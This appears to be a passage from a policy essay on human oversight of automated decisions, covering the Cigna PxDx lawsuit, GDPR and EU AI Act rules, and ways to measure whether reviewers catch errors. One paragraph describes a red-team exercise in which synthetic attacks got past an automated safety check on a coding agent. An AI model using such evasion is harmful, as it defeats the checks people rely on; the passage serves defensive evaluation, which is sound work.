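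A gap in responsibility can still open because each person knows only part of what is happening. The operator knows she isn't reading the files, but not that developers will train on her clicks. The developers know they are training on approvals, but assume that someone checked the claims. The manager knows how many claims each operator gets, but has never asked what the developers do with the decisions. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the general difficulty the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them seems responsible for it.

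The office could close this gap, because anyone who had all three facts could foresee the damage. Whoever set up the retraining should have made sure that someone had all three.

### The people who set the quota

A natural reply to both Elish and Matthias is that responsibility moves to the people who set the quotas, the defaults and the retraining rules. They often meet the three conditions better than the operator does. The manager who raised the workload from 42 claims to 210 knew the number, could have chosen another, and had much longer than two minutes to decide.

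A target can also restrict what an operator decides. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, a post on the advocacy site HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average of a caseload instead, a worker who gave one patient two extra days would have had to cut two days from other patients' stays. Either way, whoever set the target left the worker very little to decide.

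People higher up the chain of responsibility don't always have a free choice. A minister may have cut the manager's budget. After Anthropic changed the default, a team's coding agent may have stopped asking for approval without the team ever discussing it, while Anthropic can't know how carefully each team was reading the approval prompts. Each of them is responsible for the part of the arrangement they control.

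### The operator who stops looking

None of this excuses an operator who had time to check and didn't. Philosophers often handle such cases by *tracing*, which means looking for an earlier choice that led to the failure. A drunk driver can't brake in time, but he is to blame because he chose to drink before driving. An operator who got used to approving claims without checking them when she still had ten minutes for each one can't excuse a missed error by saying she no longer notices errors. But if she began doing so because 210 claims arrived every morning, most of the blame traces back to the manager.

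Even then, she knows she isn't reading the files. She can't check every file in two minutes, but she can tell her manager so, or refuse to sign for claims she never opened. By signing, she assures the claimant, and later the developers, that someone has checked. She is responsible for that false assurance, even if not for the error in the file. How much anyone can fairly expect of her depends on what she risks by speaking up, so a clerk on a temporary contract has a better excuse than a senior doctor.

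The operator's share of the blame doesn't reduce the manager's, just as two people who steal a piano together are each guilty of the whole theft. If the office disciplines the operator, it still has to deal with the manager who assigned her 210 claims a day.

### Cigna's batch denials

The American health insurer Cigna is a documented case, although the company disputes important parts of it. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna's PxDx system, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. Software compares each bill for a listed procedure with the patient's diagnosis. If the two match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs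 the refusal. Former employees said that the directors signed refusals in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna has since told a court that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. But one director refused 121,000 claims in two months, and even a doctor who worked 40 hours a week and did nothing else would have had only about ten seconds for each. Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about these counts.

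The company wrote in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed with the patients who are suing it, that PxDx was designed to speed up payment, and that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. It added, in a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), that the review happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Whether PxDx counts as AI or an algorithm matters little here, since a doctor can approve the results of a simple list as carelessly as those of a complex model.

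Cigna's best argument is that the doctors had little left to decide. If experts have already determined that a test isn't justified for a certain diagnosis, comparing two codes is clerical work, and ten seconds may be enough. But the codes don't capture a doctor's reasonable suspicion, which mattered in the case of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor insured through Cigna. His own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, which he could hardly have had without a test. Anyone who read the file carefully could have seen the problem. An outside reviewer found the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

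Cigna may also have planned the quick signatures from the start. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014, Cigna officials considered adding a nerve test to the list, which they estimated would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If each review had cost a few hundred dollars, Cigna would have lost money on every refusal. On these figures, the savings depended on doctors not reading carefully, so the lack of careful reading was not a gradual result of workload.

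The officials who added the nerve test had the estimates in front of them, could have left it off, and had time to consider, so they meet the conditions of responsibility much better than a doctor with a batch of 50 refusals on her screen. But the doctors' names were on the letters, and ProPublica published several of them. No one has reported that PxDx learned from the doctors' approvals, so the case is evidence about routine approval and who answers for it, but not about retraining.

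### What the court has decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. They say their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise because doctors used the system. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd held that a plan promising a medical director's decision can't reasonably be read to let an algorithm decide while the director only "pushes the button".

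At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true, so Drozd made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did. He also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits, because they hadn't identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money. Cigna could therefore have broken its promise about who would refuse these bills even if it was right to refuse all of them.

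Three of the six patients dropped out of what remained of the case. Cigna gave evidence that it had not used PxDx on their claims, and they had no evidence that it had. In August 2026, the two sides agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to dismiss a fourth, which left two. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court for permission to sue on behalf of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed to exchange arguments about this request until March 2027. The court's existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

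The patients are suing Cigna, not its doctors, so no doctor is a legal crumple zone here. Cigna's defence still relies on the doctors' signatures.

### Scores that others draw strongly upon

Drozd was interpreting a promise in an insurance plan. European privacy law applies a similar test whether or not anyone has promised a human decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if it is based solely on automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

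Under guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a reviewer's click is not enough by itself to take a decision outside Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a case in which the score and the decision came from different companies (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.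 According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. SCHUFA could explain it, but would otherwise not have had to do so under the rules on automated decisions.

The judgment doesn't define "strongly", and an approval rate alone may not show whether a lender draws strongly on a score. If the two invented benefits offices were lenders that bought their proposals from an agency, both would accept 99.1% of them, but operators in the second would check every case. Both would draw strongly on the score if the phrase refers to how often the outcome follows it, but perhaps only the first would if it refers to how much the score influences people's judgement.

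### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may automate more decisions than before, but they must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them give their side, provide human intervention and allow them to contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply to sensitive information, such as health data.

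According to *Automated decision-making*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the rules apply if a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. Parliament used the same test for law enforcement in the Data Protection Act's section on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which refers to involvement "in the taking of the decision". Someone who only hears an appeal afterwards would therefore not count as meaningful involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* gives a similar reading, in which a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

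The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and will withdraw the old guidance once the new version is final. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

If operators at the benefits office open 15% of the files, people have arguably decided those claims, while the other 85% are automated decisions that an operator approved without opening the file. All the claimants get the same letter. Those whose files nobody opened have a right to the safeguards, but neither they nor the office can tell who they are unless the office records which files operators opened. The office could solve this problem by offering the safeguards to everyone.

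### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations arrange human oversight, but its detailed duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the Act would cover the invented office if it were in the EU.

Under Article 14, the company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Awareness of the bias may not help much, given Parasuraman and Manzey's findings on training. A developer could satisfy the awareness requirement with a good manual and a prominent warning, and operators might still miss 85% of the errors.

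Article 15 deals with feedback loops. If a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future input. A label copied from an approved output is such an input. It is less clear whether the article applies when developers retrain a model once a year and install the result as a new version, because the model doesn't learn while people are using it. The article doesn't apply to delegation, in which the model stays the same and only its permissions grow.

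Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems, which the Act calls *deployers*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements correspond closely to the three conditions of responsibility. Competence and training help an operator understand what she is approving, and authority allows her to refuse. "Support" could well include enough time, though the Act sets no minimum. On that reading, an office that gave each operator 210 claims a day would be breaking the law, and it couldn't shift responsibility for the breach onto the operators.

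Courts can't have tested this, because these duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

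### Whether to keep requiring a human

Some legal scholars think requirements for human oversight can do harm. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. He argues that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An official who would never let a doubtful system decide alone may agree to use it if a person has to sign off on its decisions. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could use the algorithm.

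In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise lawmakers for adding a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, as if the strengths of the two would simply combine. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide. Lawmakers also often fail to specify the person's role. The paper distinguishes nine kinds, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting people's dignity, slowing a process down and taking responsibility. An operator with two minutes a claim slows the system down and gives the office someone to hold responsible, but she corrects few errors. Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers specify the role and then regulate the technology, the people and the organisation together, as they do with railways and nuclear reactors.

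The Cigna lawsuit provides a good argument for keeping the requirement, because without it the patients would have had no claim left about how Cigna reached its decisions. Of the two claims that survived Drozd's order, one relies on the plan's promise of a medical director and the other on a California statute that, according to the patients, reserves such refusals for licensed physicians. But Green could reply that Cigna had used its system for more than a decade before the patients sued, and that Cigna's lawyers had approved the system.

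Hurried approval still does some good. The benefits office's operators prevent 90 wrong decisions a year, and checking all 10,000 claims at two minutes each takes them 333 hours. If they spent those hours properly checking 2,000 randomly chosen claims, they would find about 120 errors. But the office would then have to admit that nobody had looked at the other 8,000, and Article 22 would clearly apply to those. So an office has a legal reason to prefer hurried approval, even though it catches fewer errors, as long as the regulator accepts quick approvals as human decisions.

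That seems a reason to enforce the requirement more strictly rather than abolish it. If the office had to prove that its operators found errors, as Green proposes for new systems, it would gain nothing from having them merely click "approve". Otherwise, his objection is hard to answer, because the requirement lets the office tell 10,000 claimants that a person reviewed their case.

### Single decisions and gradual drift

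Suppose operators in the benefits office catch 60% of errors in the first year, 30% in the second, 15% in the third and 5% in the fourth. No single claim marks the point at which review stopped being meaningful. The rules for assigning responsibility differ in whether someone applying them would notice the decline.

| Rule | What it examines | Could it reach gradual drift? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, including SCHUFA | A decision about one person | Only indirectly, through complaints |
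| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | A decision about one person | Only indirectly, through complaints |
| AI Act Article 14 | The design of a system | Partly, if the design lets overseers notice changes |
| AI Act Article 15 | Learning after release | Yes for feedback into the model, no for delegation |
| AI Act Article 26 | Staffing and monitoring by the deployer | Yes, if monitoring includes the operators |
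| Court order of the kind sought against Cigna | A company's handling of a whole class of claims | Yes, but usually after the harm |

Rules about individual decisions depend on people complaining, and few do. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, nobody would look again at 285,000 of 300,000 refusals. A regulator who receives one complaint can in principle investigate the whole office, but a claimant who complains in the fourth year of a system's use cannot know that reviewers were more careful in the first year.

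Drozd noted that the patients could seek a court order requiring Cigna to change its practices, which would protect members who never appealed. The GDPR gives organisations a reason to look for drift without waiting for a lawsuit. Under Article 35, they must assess the risks of certain kinds of processing in advance and review that assessment when the risk changes. A fall in the catch rate from 60% to 5% is surely such a change, but an office that tracks only approvals would see only a rise in its approval rate from 96.4% to 99.7%.

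Article 26 has a similar weakness. Deployers must monitor their systems, but the article doesn't require them to measure how many errors their operators catch. They must also keep each system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. If an office kept them only for the minimum, the logs from the first year would be gone by the time anyone asked what had changed.

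## How monitoring can reveal the loop

If the benefits office's approval rate rises from 96.4% to 99.7%, its operators may have gone from catching 60% of errors to catching 5%. Or they may still be catching 60%, while the system's error rate has fallen from 6% to 0.5%.

### One equation, two unknowns

If operators reject only wrong outputs, the override rate is the error rate times the share of errors they catch. An override rate of 0.9% could therefore mean that 6% of outputs are wrong and operators catch 15% of the errors, or that 1% are wrong and they catch 90%.

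Real operators also reject some correct outputs, which makes them look more vigilant than they are. If the office's operators wrongly rejected 0.5% of the 9,400 correct proposals, the log would show 137 overrides instead of 90, with no more errors caught. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends monitoring whether overrides are right as well as whether they occur. This takes little time because there are so few overrides. Rechecking all 137 at ten minutes each would take about 23 hours.

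An override rate of zero can show that a reviewer isn't checking, if it lasts long enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is surely right over a year. But in a single day of 42 claims, a perfect reviewer would find nothing to reject about 7% of the time if the system were wrong on 6% of claims, and about two-thirds of the time if it were wrong on 1%.

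### What ordinary logs can add

Most software records when an operator opened a case and when she decided it. If a case takes ten minutes to read and she approved it after 20 seconds, she didn't read it. If only a fifth of decisions took long enough for a proper check, the operators probably caught no more than about a fifth of the errors. A long time is weaker evidence that she read the case, since she may have left it open while she answered the phone.

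Decision times can also fall for a harmless reason. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display for people checking an AI agent's work. It set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. So an office needs to know when its displays changed before it interprets decision times, and it shouldn't use operators' confidence as a substitute for measuring the share of errors they catch.

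If the office assigns claims at random, comparing operators can put an upper limit on the share of errors one of them catches, which an ordinary log rarely does. Suppose one operator overrides 24 of 1,000 claims and another overrides three of 1,000. The system made roughly as many errors for each, so the difference comes from the operators. If the first rejected only wrong outputs, the system is wrong on at least 2.4% of claims, and the second caught at most about one error in eight. The argument fails if the first operator also rejected correct outputs, and the comparison doesn't help if all operators approve equally readily.

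The same reasoning applies to the time of day. If claims arrive in no particular order, the system is as accurate late in a shift as early in it, so a fall in overrides during the shift suggests a change in the operators rather than the system. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, describes a study of airport screeners with a heavy workload. The share of planted threats they found dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell increasingly fast.

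It is unclear how common declining vigilance is in real workplaces. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of the decline, but only four from real workplaces, with mixed results. One found that radar operators got worse after 30 or 45 minutes, while another, with 16 operators, found no decline. The EU lets airport screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, but little is known about how their performance changes over time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. An office would do better to look at its own figures than to adopt a time limit from elsewhere.

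Requiring operators to write reasons for approvals as well as rejections may also help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this and an audit of a sample of approvals. An auditor could check whether each reason includes anything from the file that wasn't in the system's summary. The same reason repeated across 300 approvals is a bad sign, though it may be correct if the claims are simple.

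Logs should also show what happened after each override. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) holds that oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. If supervisors quietly reverse half the overrides, the operators' effective catch rate is half what the office thinks.

### A register of what the system may do

None of these logs covers delegation, because claims that no longer need approval produce no approval record. The office therefore needs a dated register of changes to the system's permissions, its thresholds and the types of case it handles. Each entry should include who made the change and the evidence for it.

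Without a register, even ordinary figures are easy to misread. At a 15% catch rate, operators approve 99.1% of all claims. If the office stops reviewing simple claims, they approve 96.7% of the remaining complex ones. A manager would see the override rate almost quadruple overnight, although neither the system nor the operators had changed.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses a model to predict suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts within 30 days. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked how many flagged patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year and 136 from February 2021, after the hospital had started applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, it was still only 22. Nothing links this expansion to routine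 approvals, but it shows why monitoring should track when changes happen and which types of case are included. Without that information, someone might have retrained a model that was working much as before.

The register also has to record the permissions in effect, which may differ from the ones users wrote. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as permission to run anything in Python, but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A count of the rules in those files would therefore overstate what the agent may do unchecked in auto mode, though it would be accurate in another mode.

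### Seeded errors

The office can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. It takes real claims, replaces the correct proposal with a wrong one, and mixes these claims into the queue. If operators reject 30 of 200 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 15%, plus or minus about five percentage points. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used one planted error per person.

Dividing the 0.9% override rate by the 15% catch rate gives an error rate of 6%. The catch rate is uncertain, and a range of 10% to 20% puts the error rate between 4.5% and 9%. That still rules out a system with a 1% error rate whose operators catch 90% of its errors.

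Operators need only about seven hours to review 200 seeds at two minutes each. Making good seeds takes longer. The office has to intercept every decision on a seed before a letter goes out, because a seeded refusal that reached a real claimant would do the harm the test is meant to prevent. It also has to keep the seeds out of its approval statistics and training data.

Seeded errors won't include any that their writer hasn't thought of, such as counting a wage twice. One remedy is to copy real errors that operators missed. Copying the errors they caught would fill the test with easy ones and make the catch rate look too high.

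The same flawed cases can also show why operators miss errors. Suppose operators decide some of them without seeing the system's proposal. If they get 60% right, but catch only 15% of the errors when they see the proposal, they have the skill and aren't using it. If they get only 20% right without the proposal, the office has a training problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends periodically measuring how many of these cases operators get right without the proposal.

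### Planted guns at airports

Airports have the longest experience with seeding. Their X-ray machines add recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who spots something presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test image. If it was, she has to look at the bag again without it.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. About 100 per person were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences and the rest is chance. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the paper recommends at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on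 average.

By that standard, the benefits office can learn something about its overall performance from its 200 seeds, but very little about any one operator's. If ten operators share the seeds equally, each gets only 20, so a manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would mostly be punishing bad luck.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also found more of the smuggled items. A score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of passing a covert test by almost half. But screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. The planted images therefore rank screeners reasonably well but overstate how much all of them catch. The office's own 15% is probably also an upper estimate, more useful for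 comparisons over time than as an exact figure.

Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret. The screeners' hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, which may not have been enough to prevent recognition.

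Some seeds are also recognizable as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. Based on the combined ratings, 34% of the images looked faulty or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners may learn to look for signs of a fake instead of for weapons. An office that made its seeds by typing an absurd income into a file would run the same risk.

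An agency can collect test results without using them. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that the Transportation Security Administration had incomplete data on planted images for every year from 2009 to 2014. Some airports' software couldn't upload the results. The agency hadn't done a national analysis of the data it did have, and pass rates in one of its covert testing programmes had probably been too high. The agency has since fixed the reporting. A later GAO report with the same title found that one of the agency's two testing offices still relied largely on professional judgment, instead of a risk assessment, to decide which threats to test.

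Seeding also changes the catch rate it measures, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely occur. Airports plant threats partly to make them less rare. Adding 200 seeds to the benefits office's queue raises the share of wrong proposals from 6% to about 8%. If the system were wrong on only 0.9% of claims, the share would more than triple. Operators may then check more carefully, which is good for claimants, but their catch rate could fall again once the seeding stops.

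The results from airport screening show that an organisation can run seeded tests at a huge scale for years. They are weaker evidence about people who approve a recommendation, because the screeners searched for threats themselves, on machines that didn't detect explosives automatically.

### Blind review

Blind review looks for real errors instead of planted ones. A second clerk decides a random sample of approved claims from the file alone, and someone settles the disagreements. In the benefits office, 510 of the 9,910 approved claims (5.1%) are wrong. A sample of 400 would contain about 21 of them and estimate the rate to within about two percentage points.

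The office made 90 overrides and approved about 510 errors, so operators caught about 15% of roughly 600 errors. Because of chance in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 23%. If the seeds had suggested a catch rate of 40%, the office would know that they were much easier to spot than real errors. This check alone justifies running the two tests together.

Checking a sample of 400 files at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements. This method also becomes inefficient as systems improve. If only 0.5% of approved claims were wrong, the sample would contain about two errors, and the estimated error rate would be nearly useless. The office could then sample more heavily where mistakes are likely or do the most harm, as long as it corrected for this when calculating the overall rate.

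Reviewers can also be wrong. They may be out of practice, or share a misunderstanding with the system because both learned from the same past decisions. The review may not be blind if the file opens with a summary the system wrote.

Once the review has found 21 wrong decisions, the office has to correct them. It also knows that nearly 500 other claimants have probably received wrong decisions, but not which ones. If the 21 claimants have something in common, such as two part-time jobs, the office can search for similar claims. An office that fears what a review might find has a reason never to start one, which is an argument for making someone else responsible for it.

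### Hiding the output at random

Neither test shows what operators would have decided without a proposal. To find out, the office can hide the system's proposals on 500 randomly chosen claims and have operators decide from the file. The system still produces the proposals, so the office can compare them with the operators' decisions afterwards.

Suppose the operators' own decisions differ from the hidden proposals on 43 of the 500 claims, or 8.6%. When operators can see the proposals, they reject only 0.9%, so most of the disagreement disappears. This isn't necessarily bad, because seeing the proposals may prevent operators' mistakes. But if a review of the 43 disagreements finds the system wrong in 29 and the operators wrong in 14, most of the lost disagreement would have corrected the system's errors.

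The effect of a system's output may also change over time. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a study by Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. Anyone who measured only the first months would have concluded that the judges followed the tool. A small random group every month is therefore more useful than a large one in January.

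Deciding 500 claims from the file takes 83 hours. The ethical concerns depend on the decision. A claimant in the random group waits a little longer and probably gets a more careful decision, but a patient might go without a warning. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, describe withholding alerts as a perpetual randomised trial and argue that it becomes harder to justify once clinicians rely on the tool. By then, patients without an alert may be at risk or receive less than their share of the hospital's attention.

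Having operators record their own answer before they see the system's proposal is less disruptive, because they all still get the system's help. But an operator who knows the proposal will appear next may not try very hard.

A more drastic method than hiding outputs is to issue arbitrary ones deliberately. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to separate changes that a model causes from changes that would have happened anyway. The method sorts cases into groups, gives each group a fixed prediction for a while, then swaps the predictions. If cases of a certain kind become more common whenever they receive a certain prediction, the predictions are probably the cause. The method detected such effects well in artificial and partly artificial data, but it also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no effect to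 find. It could suit a website that recommends videos, but a benefits office can't refuse people arbitrarily to test for an effect.

### A test set from outside the loop

To find out whether retraining has made the system worse, developers need cases labelled by people who had not seen its output. They run each new version on these cases before releasing it.

Suppose the office has 1,000 such claims, and the old version gets 60 wrong while the retrained one gets 90 wrong. Because both versions decided the same claims, the office can look at where they differ. If the new version gets 50 claims wrong that the old one got right, and 20 right that the old one got wrong, the increase in errors is very unlikely to be due to chance. Agreement with recorded decisions might have stayed at 99.1% throughout.

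Something other than the approvals may have caused the fall, such as another change by the developers or retraining that went badly. To find out, the developers could train two versions on the same claims, one with the decisions operators had approved and the other with independent labels. If the second does better on the test set, the approved decisions caused the fall. This test needs enough independently labelled claims for training as well as testing, which is probably why hardly anyone does it.

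Anthropic's work on Claude Code's automated check shows the value of keeping some test cases from developers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of attacks that had got past the check and kept another set to itself. The strengthened check caught about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic couldn't have tuned the check to the hidden attacks because it never saw them. The attacks were synthetic, and Anthropic warns against treating the result as a miss rate for real use.

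A test set becomes less reliable over time because courts reinterpret the rules and because developers who choose among versions by their scores on the same 1,000 claims gradually fit the system to those claims. The office can replace the oldest claims with ones from the random group for which it hid the system's proposals, as long as it keeps them out of training.

An average over the whole set can also miss a problem that affects few people. If 300 of the office's 10,000 claimants have two jobs, and the system's error rate on their claims rises from 20% to 60%, its overall error rate rises only from 6% to 7.2%. On 1,000 test claims, that means 72 errors instead of 60, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 30 or so two-job claims in the set, errors rise from six to 18. Checking subgroups makes a hospital's monitor more sensitive, but the hospital needs more data to set the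 thresholds and has to allow for the number of comparisons, as Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. With 20 groups and a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm in each, there would be one false alarm on average.

### When doctors trust a failing model

Hospitals often can't label a test set afterwards, because treatment has already changed patients' outcomes. One workaround is to monitor the model only on patients who received no extra treatment. But if doctors use the model's predictions to decide whom to treat, how much they trust the model also determines which patients remain to be monitored.

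Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) simulated what this does to a monitoring system in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. The monitor adds up the differences between predictions and outcomes among untreated patients and raises an alarm when the total becomes too large. The simulated doctors had three levels of trust in the predictions. Some ignored them. Some treated patients at a rate equal to the predicted risk, so they treated 30% of patients with a 30% risk. The rest treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it.

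The researchers then made the model inaccurate by changing patients' true risk. In one setting, the risk changed mainly for patients at the highest risk. Doctors' trust in the model delayed the alarm substantially, because trusting doctors treated those patients and so removed them from the monitored group. In the other setting, risk changed at both ends of the scale. Trust made little difference and may even have brought the alarm forward, because it left more low-risk patients in the monitored group, and their risk had changed a good deal.

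Doctors' trust in a model hides its failures only among the patients for whom they act on its predictions, so failures can still show up among other patients. Similarly, a lender that refuses everyone its model rates as a bad risk can't find out which of them would have repaid.

Retraining also delayed alarms. When the simulated change was large, retraining postponed the median alarm by 80 patients. When the change was small, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, often because retraining had already repaired the model. This repair depended on retraining the simulated models on the real outcomes of untreated patients, so a model retrained on its own approved outputs would not be repaired in this way.

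The method depends on recorded information explaining which patients doctors choose, or at least on any distortion staying constant. In the worst case the researchers tried, doctors changed how they chose patients just as the model began to fail, and the chance of detecting the failure fell by 30%. The researchers consider that coincidence unlikely, but it seems more likely if doctors change their habits because they have noticed that something is wrong.

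### Working out what treatment prevented

Ansari and colleagues instead keep the treated patients in the analysis and estimate what would have happened to them without the model. Their method requires knowing the treatment's effect and how much more often doctors have given it since the model was introduced.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients and a model raises an alert for 200 of them. Sixty of the 200 deteriorate, so the alerts seem to be right 30% of the time. Another 40 patients deteriorate without an alert. Since the model was introduced, the share of patients who receive a preventive treatment has risen from 10% to 20%, and the treatment lowers the risk of deterioration by 30 percentage points. The 100 extra treatments therefore prevented 30 cases. Without them, 90 of the 200 alerted patients would have deteriorated, so the alerts are actually right 45% of the time.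 Counting the prevented cases also raises the share of cases the model finds, from 60% (60 of 100) to 69% (90 of 130).

In the researchers' simulations, when the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected figures understated the share of correct alerts by about 65% and the share of cases found by about 40%, both in relative terms. The corrected figures stayed close to the truth in all four simulated situations.

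The evidence so far is a preprint based on simulations. To use the method, a hospital needs to know the treatment's effect. If doctors give the treatment to sicker patients for reasons that aren't in the records, the estimate will be wrong, and no test on those records can rule this out. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient, and assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

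Ansari and colleagues criticise the earlier monitoring method for becoming less effective as trust grows. That method's own simulations showed this in one setting but not in the other. The second criticism is stronger. The method raises an alarm but can't show how accurate the model now is, which a hospital needs to know before deciding whether to switch the model off.

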